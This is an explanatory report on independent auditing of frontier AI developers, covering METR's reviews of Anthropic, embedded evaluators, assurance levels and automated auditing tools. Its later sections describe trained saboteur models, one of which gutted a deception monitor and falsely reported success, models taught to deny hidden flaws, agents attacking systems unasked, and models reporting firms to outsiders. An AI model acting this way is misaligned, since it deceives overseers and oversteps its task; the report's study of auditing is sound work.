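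Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them. A description of what a monitoring system missed could help someone evade the system, and a future model might learn from the description if it ended up in the model's training data. But failures are more dangerous to publish than successes, so a company that removes only dangerous material will still tend to look better than it is, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

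One remedy would be for a government inspector or a rival evaluator to read the same examples as METR and say whether they agree with it, without publishing the examples. The PCAOB's inspectors do a similar job for audits of company accounts. Nobody yet has the job of inspecting METR's work this way.

### Two reviews of automated research

In May 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through automated research and development (METR, 2026). The worry is that AI systems could speed up dangerous work, including building more capable AI. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence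 in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

METR's second review of this topic, from November, covers the August report and draws on far more internal data. The results of the three reviews look rather alike:

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Was the risk low? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research | The report and some non-public material | Yes, but largely on other evidence | The survey proved little |
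| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal report only | Yes, mainly because capabilities were limited | The evidence could not rule out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research | The internal report and extensive other data | Yes | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

In each review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized how the company had supported or presented it. A company could truthfully report that a reviewer accepted its conclusion and leave out the criticism.

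The last criticism in the table comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the public could hardly have reached it alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, but it omitted this uncertainty. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

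Some findings led to changes. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report along the lines of the May review. METR also published a test of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks and found gaps in what the system covered. OpenAI later widened the coverage. Either company could have refused to make changes, as Facebook did with some of its civil rights auditors' recommendations.

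### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much closer arrangement, in which every frontier developer would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down how fast they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Bringing in outside evaluators is the first step in his plan because a promise to slow down is worth little if outsiders can't verify it.

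These evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He committed Anthropic to this arrangement regardless of what its competitors did, and called on governments to require it of those competitors.

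Krywko reports that the evaluators would have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement had begun. It had meanwhile signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It gave up its veto over publication and said it would require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance,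 such as customer data or the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This permission matters because METR's review of the February report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence.

### Capture and redaction

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them. But he also worries that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will almost become friends with the people they have to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

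Chiodo's two demands are hard to satisfy together. Auditors who talk to engineers every day will learn things that no document contains, but they will also come to like some of the engineers. Factory inspectors were easier on places they had visited before, which suggests that capture is a real danger. Rotating some of the evaluators each year would help, though it would mean losing some of the knowledge they had built up. Giving the final say on each report to METR staff who don't work in Anthropic's offices would also help.

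Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", which seems too strong. No company could let outsiders publish its customers' data or instructions for stealing its models, and an evaluator who insisted on that would never be given access. Edwards, whose objection is more careful, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

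In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the results of a study with deep access to internal data. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is partly a safety reason, since Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this assessment, which sounds much broader than the narrow categories of three weeks earlier.

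METR was able to disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't interpret that evidence for themselves. This matters because METR says much of it was open to several plausible readings.

Redaction also seems to become a bigger problem as access improves. The lightweight October review appeared without any redactions, perhaps because the reviewers had seen so little. Evaluators who see a company's most sensitive data will base their conclusions on things they can't publish. The public then has to take more on trust, and whether that is reasonable depends on who the evaluators are.

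### The dispute over METR's independence

According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident with OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee has left to work at METR. Critics also point to ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

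METR responds that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models.

Gyges (2026) argues in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client, such as having lived with or dated someone who works there, would have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away.

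Critics of METR worry about opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might be too lenient, while one with a background in effective altruism might be too alarmed about AI. METR's published work doesn't look especially lenient, since each of its three reviews criticized Anthropic's reports, though each also ended by agreeing with the company that the risk was low. Neither the criticism nor the agreement is good evidence of bias, because the reports may really have been weak and the risk may really have been low.

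The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the access as permanent, but Anthropic can still end it. METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but it couldn't do this work without Anthropic's data, and an evaluator might soften a report to keep its access, much as an accountant might to keep a client. A law that gave evaluators a right to continued access would remove this pressure, and Amodei has asked for one.

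### Paying Accenture

Accenture, the consulting firm that is Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, has more obvious conflicts of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will place people inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test the safeguards. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

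Anthropic set stricter criteria in its own October announcement, which said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but its programmers use the product that its evaluators will be judging. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had earlier proposed a law under which developers would hire evaluators with no financial ties to them. A system would rate the evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one. The proposal was similar to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

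Anthropic admitted the problem in its announcement about Accenture, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. That is true, but Anthropic could have let someone else choose the firm without waiting for a fund.

### How many reviews the evaluators could do

The test at OpenAI took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks, so someone who works 46 weeks a year could do nearly eight such tests. METR published its two November reports on Anthropic three weeks after Anthropic announced access for six people. If all six worked on the reports the whole time, the two reports together took 18 person-weeks, though the six had some access before the announcement and colleagues may have helped. A team of six has 276 person-weeks a year, enough for about 46 tests like the one at OpenAI or 15 pairs of reports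 like the November ones.

Anthropic's August report covered three topics: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. If six developers each published two such reports a year, there would be 36 topics to review. At 18 person-weeks per topic, the reviews would take only 14 people working full time.

METR's actual output has been lower. Between the start of 2026 and early November, it published at least seven reviews, tests and investigations of frontier developers, including its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. At that pace, METR would need more than four years to cover one year's 36 topics. The number of staff isn't the only limit, because they also do other research and can start a review only when a company gives them access.

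Even 18 person-weeks is only about four person-months, a tenth of the lowest estimate specialists gave Stein and colleagues for a thorough audit of one new model. Reviews take less work largely because the reviewers rely on tests the company has already run. That reduction in work is less valuable if, as METR suspects at Anthropic, the company's tests might not detect a serious problem.

Accenture could add many embedded evaluators. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc. If Anthropic spent half its share on evaluators who cost $500,000 a year each, it could pay for 200 of them for five years, many times the number METR has placed there. But nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, and its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said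 that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

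## Standards for grading audits and qualifying auditors

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for such standards in January 2026, with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a small American non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded after working at OpenAI. The proposal's AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit supports, not how well the company did. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's security is very poor, so a developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" hasn't told its customers what the audit found.

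Audits at the higher levels cover more of the company, because findings about one product may not apply to the company as a whole. The best-known chatbot may be well controlled while staff use an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A model that behaves well in conversation may do harm once other software lets it take long chains of actions.

### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates, and their later dates assumed that serious investment would begin soon.

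| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

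At AAL-1, auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The company gives them an organisation chart, some internal documents and written statements about how it trained the model, which they mostly take on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They can't rule out abilities that take more skill to draw out, models nobody mentioned to them, or deliberate concealment. They would typically conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier AI.

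AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get a partial view of the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computers, and a history of past incidents. They interview staff in several departments, rerun some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and rules that nobody follows. It can miss problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, and it relies on the company not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. They suggest roughly defining a leading developer as any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

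At AAL-3, several accredited auditors work with the company for years. They have white-box access to every model and may investigate any concern. They follow major decisions as managers make them, read internal messages about safety, and account for the company's computing power so that it can't secretly train a large model. Most attempts at concealment would fail, but the auditors still have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

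AAL-4 is meant for auditing a company or country that is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, and think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Separate teams would make surprise inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers, but even they could miss a completely new way of cheating.

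Real audits don't fit neatly into these levels. METR's November reports on Anthropic drew on far more internal data than AAL-1 requires, but came out three weeks after the evaluators' access began, while AAL-2 takes months. Accenture could not get above AAL-2 while Anthropic pays it directly, however much access its staff have, because from AAL-3 up someone other than the auditee must pay. Readers would learn more from separate grades for time, access and independence than from a single number, though buyers would probably find one number easier to use.

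### One claim at four levels

In the earlier example, a company says no single employee can copy its model. The lists of evidence from Brundage and colleagues suggest what an auditor would need to check this claim, though the paper doesn't work through it.

| Level | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's written statement, its security policy, an interview with the person in charge | Staff may ignore the policy |
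| AAL-2 | Access records from a sample of systems, past incidents, interviews with engineers, attempted break-ins by security specialists | There may be a badly protected copy on a system that nobody sampled |
| AAL-3 | An inspection of every system that holds the weights, constant monitoring of access, internal messages about exceptions to the rules | Someone may have compromised the monitoring or the hardware |
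| AAL-4 | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, surprise visits by separate teams, rewards for reporting theft | A thief may use a method that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly queries the model, and queries can't reveal who is able to copy it. An AAL-1 audit could therefore provide reasonable evidence about what the model refuses to do, but little evidence about theft beyond the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor might find records of an engineer approving her own transfer, even though the policy requires two people to approve each one. But the company may also have sent a copy of the weights to a customer's data centre, and the auditor's sample might not include it.

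Theft is a realistic worry, since at least two frontier developers have had research stolen. It is hard to rule out. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying a model's weights out on a USB stick, which takes a moment and would make all the safeguards on the public product irrelevant.

### Keeping auditors independent

Under the proposal, lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs. Banning the whole team from owning shares would exclude many people with the right skills, because AI researchers often hold shares from earlier jobs and can't quickly sell shares in a private company. People who move between auditors and developers would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit, but not lead it. The official leader might still be a front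 for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that leaders sign their findings, a practice that has improved audits of company accounts.

An audit firm also shouldn't depend on one client. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm whose only work was auditing six frontier developers for equal fees would get about 17 per cent from each, which is above both thresholds. It would need other kinds of clients, or the threshold would have to be higher.

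Developers now negotiate a separate, usually confidential contract with each evaluator. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to pick whichever evaluator accepts the least access. Under these terms, auditors would choose their own tests and could widen their inquiry as they learned more. If a developer refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

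Brundage and colleagues are least definite about payment. They say fees must not depend on the audit's result, and that the money might come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, or customers in fields such as health care, instead of from the auditee. They don't choose between these sources because there is little evidence beyond a few studies like the Gujarat experiment, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they have little reason to pay for research into harms their policies exclude.

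The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, proposes a single independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Auditees would then lose their power over auditors' income, but the new body would have power over every evaluator's accreditation and budget, so much would depend on who ran it.

### The evaluators' own ties

Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists the institute's donors, which include several foundations, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides more than half the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. The proposal's dozens of co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and of AIUC, which has an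 interest in promoting its certification scheme.

Many of these organisations would gain if developers had to undergo more audits. AVERI itself plans only pilot audits, and it is open about its donors. This group was unlikely to conclude that audits weren't worth the money, though its ties don't make the proposal wrong.

AVERI's staff also helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AVERI, METR, Transluce and five other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, among other things. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard".

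In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps in its rules on evaluator independence. By this account, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator owned by a competitor of the auditee must disclose this, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Evaluators' donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an example, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves his sister's AI company to start an evaluator. Their father funds the evaluator and has also invested in her company. While the brother is evaluating her model, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

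Any list of forbidden ties will miss some. But a rule about job offers would be easy to write, and the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would deal with recent employment. The evaluator's hope of being invited back is the hardest problem to solve because disclosure does nothing about it.

The Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published soon after Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies. The more than 100 signatories want each company to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree with the company or each other. They also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, would seem to fail that last condition.

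### Finding enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluations of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. By the earlier estimates, six developers alone might need that many people. Money is a smaller obstacle than staffing, since the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its arrangement with Accenture would pay for up to 200 audits at the AAL-2 price.

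The proposed solution is an accreditation programme with a basic certificate and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work and learn on the job. Academics, including graduate students, could train as part-time auditors. A large accounting or law firm could lead an audit and hire specialists for the parts it doesn't understand, as long as it took responsibility for the whole audit. Auditors would also get some legal protection, because a small non-profit might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues warn that poorly designed protection could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

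One proposal is for a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Several governments would appoint its board, which seems wise given how quickly a single government has weakened the PCAOB. Until such a body exists, its proponents want public reports at least every quarter on how many auditors there are and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These figures would help lawmakers avoid requiring more audits than competent auditors can carry out. Some American states are already setting up ways to register auditors.

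### Who qualifies the auditors

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the White House accord on outside assessment and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the question is fair. Several schemes partly answer it, and they differ in whether anyone tests the AI system or only checks the paperwork.

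ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, such as having competent and impartial auditors. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that another firm qualified in July.

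These standards cover paperwork and whether staff follow it. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that an organisation can have excellent documents and still use a hiring model that produces biased results. Brown has a commercial interest in this point, as the head of an audit firm that sells tests of systems, but the PIP breast implant case supports it.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out a plan for a new profession of qualified AI auditors. According to Brown, a group of interested organisations will develop the profession's foundations, including a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, and an £11 million fund will support innovation. The plan would assess auditors rather than systems or paperwork, so a well-qualified auditor could still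 take a job that consists only of reading policies. The government website now labels the roadmap as the work of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so the plan's future depends on that government's successors.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC announced a joint AI certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk that AI systems and agents pose. One of the two examinations it combines is SOC 2, in which a licensed accountant checks a company's controls over its information systems, such as who can open customer files. The accountant looks at records and at whether the controls work, but doesn't test how an AI model behaves. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the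 AICPA is also consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria.

The other half is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Assessors review the company's policies, and every quarter testers attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data. AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes that regularly tests the system. Accounting firms can become assessors, and Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become one in November.

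Quarterly tests are much better than yearly ones, though a company that updates its agent every week will release about 13 versions between tests. The number of attacks matters too, because by the rule of three, an agent that resisted 1,000 independent attacks could still fail three times in a thousand. AIUC also has mixed incentives, because it writes the standard and sells insurance for AI agents. It loses money if the agents it insures cause damage, which is a reason to be strict, but a very strict standard would attract fewer customers.

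### Whether it is too early for standards

Critics worry that early standards will make weak tests permanent. New York's hiring law, for example, prescribes one ratio, which some auditors calculated from randomly generated scores. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, cites evidence that the law was "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior". Brundage and colleagues share the worry. Standards bodies take years to revise a standard, while AI changes in months, and companies that know the test will prepare for it.

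The usual argument for standards is that without them, customers can't tell a strict audit from a lax one. Suppose one auditor charges $1 million for months of work, another charges $300,000 for a few weeks, and both report no serious problems. Customers who can't see the difference won't give the developer more credit for the expensive audit, so the developer will buy the cheaper one.

The European Commission based its procedure for the EU's platform audits on ISAE 3000, an accounting standard for checking claims other than past financial results. According to Brown, there were still hardly any criteria for judging how an algorithm should behave, so each audit firm made up its own. This didn't lead to flexible, up-to-date tests, as Meta's audit showed.

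Both sides are right about different parts of an audit. Standards can require auditors to disclose their shareholdings, reports to state what the auditor could not see, and someone other than the auditee to pay, all without waiting for better science. The tests should be easy to replace, perhaps with an expiry date. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) already partly follow this division, since they specify time, access and independence but no pass mark. Without a pass mark, two honest AAL-2 auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it is safe.

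Brown would leave the rules about independence and reporting to the accounting profession, which has had them for decades. That would save time but might also strengthen the large firms that already dominate the EU's platform audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls current AI assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brown quotes the institute's wish for a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies".

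The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a badly designed scheme could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only use someone else's model, and the AICPA and AIUC offer a review of business risk. A person wrongly investigated by a welfare agency isn't a customer of either. A standard that helps the agency choose a well-audited product will help that person only if the standard covers wrongful investigations.

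## AI systems that audit other AI systems

Developers and evaluators have begun to hand much of the work of auditing to AI systems because only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI from outside the companies, and each can read only so many chatbot conversations. Better standards won't increase the number of auditors. The argument about scale rests on the assumption that an audit takes a roughly fixed number of expert hours, and automation is the most direct attempt to reduce that number.

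### How an automated audit runs

Anthropic released the best-known tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. It uses three language models: an auditor, a judge and the target, which is the model under examination. An audit goes like this:

1. A person describes a scenario in plain language. They might want to know whether the target, working as a bookkeeper, will admit a mistake when the owner of the business asks about it.
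2. The auditor model plans the conversation and plays every part except the target's. It writes the target's instructions and the owner's messages, and makes up the accounts that the target sees when it opens a file. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
3. The judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.
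4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Without a tool like Petri, researchers have to invent the business in a test scenario, write its emails, run the target model and read all the output themselves. Anthropic says Petri can cut the hands-on work of testing a new idea to minutes, and it can run many scenarios at once.

The first published results covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and said 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases. Anthropic had also built the tool and trained several of the models, so its competitors had little reason to accept the ranking.

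Anthropic handed development of Petri, its AI test tool, to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026, hoping that people would then see Petri's results as neutral (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios and describes the tool as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. But whoever runs an audit still picks the scenarios and decides what to publish. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and those audits are internal regardless of who maintains the software.

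People learn things from these audits that average scores don't show. In some of the first scenarios, the target worked for an invented company and found signs of wrongdoing in its files. Several models tried to report the company to outsiders. When the researchers changed the wrongdoing to something harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, models sometimes still tried to report it. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

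### Checking the judge's scores

A model's deception score depends heavily on which scenarios people chose, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that the model deceives people a fifth of the time. The score is mainly useful for comparing models that went through the same scenarios, and even that comparison can be wrong if the judge scores inaccurately.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to depend less on any single model. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each played out 181 scenarios with every target. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each target's 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores per target. Using several companies' models makes it less likely that one judge's preference for models from its own developer will decide the result. But the three judges could still make the same mistakes, since their developers trained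 them in similar ways, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

Checking the accuracy of an AI auditor requires comparing its scores with the truth. The UK AI Security Institute did this for software that looks for cheating in records of AI agents at work. The institute revised the software several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The institute still treats its published figures as lower bounds. NIST had people check every case of successful cheating that its automated review reported, which removes most false alarms but doesn't find the cases the software missed.

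Auditors can also detect cheating without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds ways to cheat into a set of programming tasks, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is much more reliable than a judge's opinion. However, it covers only cheats that someone thought of in advance, and much of what auditors care about, such as flattery or manipulation, leaves no such clear trace.

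### Tests with a planted flaw

Checking a judge against human readers works only if the flaw appears in the transcript, and an auditor model may fail to bring it out. To measure this, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw and see whether an auditor that hasn't been told what the flaw is can find it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early auditing game with human auditors. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams investigated it without knowing the objective. People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start from scratch repeatedly, so researchers can measure its success rate and compare different tools.

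In July 2025, Anthropic researchers tested three automated auditors:

- An investigator worked on the same hidden objective as the human teams. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to settle on an early idea and stick to it, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined what they found, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.
- A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named. In 88 per cent of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.
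- A third looked for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours. To do so it produced a large number of suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

These figures may overstate performance, at least for the investigator, because the researchers developed it on the same test they used to measure it. Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise by accident.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used many more targets. It covered 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, which made 56 targets, and taught the targets not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after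 each investigation, which counted as a success if another model judged any of them right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the target's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

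The averages hide big differences between flaws. With ordinary conversation, the investigator found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it did worse on animal welfare (37 runs) and much better on deference (41). An auditor who uses several tools will therefore probably find more flaws than an auditor who uses only the best tool. Repeating an audit also has limits. Ten more attempts will probably reveal a flaw that the investigator finds a quarter of the time, but may not reveal one that it has never found.

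The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The most successful tool worked in 87 per cent of runs on some targets that had learned the flaw from documents describing it. It helped much less with targets that had learned from examples of the behaviour. An auditor looking for a real flaw would not know in advance which kind it was.

The investigator did best with tools that need no view of the target's internals, but this result partly reflects the investigator's own limits. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, so the result is only limited evidence against Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. Real targets have also become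 more capable since these tests, so the 58 per cent figure may not apply to a current frontier model.

### False alarms and human readers

Every AuditBench target had a flaw, so the success rate can't show how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. The investigator also got ten guesses per run, which is generous. A developer that received a report with ten suspicions, most of them wrong, would have a good excuse to ignore it.

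*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that did include sound models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two without that training. One saboteur, asked to repair a program that watches AI systems for signs of deception, removed what the program was supposed to look for and reported that it had fixed the problem. The researchers ran Petri on all five models with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, which produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models had been trained to sabotage.

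Bowman classified all five models correctly, with more than 97 per cent confidence in identifying each of the three saboteurs. The other two models also raised some red flags, including a false report by one of them, but Bowman put the chance that each was a saboteur below 50 per cent. Petri's own summaries and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The evidence against the other two was in the transcripts, and the judge had almost always scored those transcripts correctly, but Petri obscured it by averaging the scores. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts show blatant sabotage and score 1, while the rest average 0.2, the overall average is 0.208, which is too close to 0.2 to notice. The averages were even less useful because all five models also misbehaved more than ordinary Claude models in ways unrelated to sabotage. The automated scores alone would have been enough in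 a comparison with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5.

This result is encouraging for audits that combine a person and a machine. Reading 2,100 transcripts at five minutes each would take 175 hours, and Bowman used the scores to choose which ones to read. But the saboteurs did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler ones might be much harder to catch. Three saboteurs and two other models are also far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

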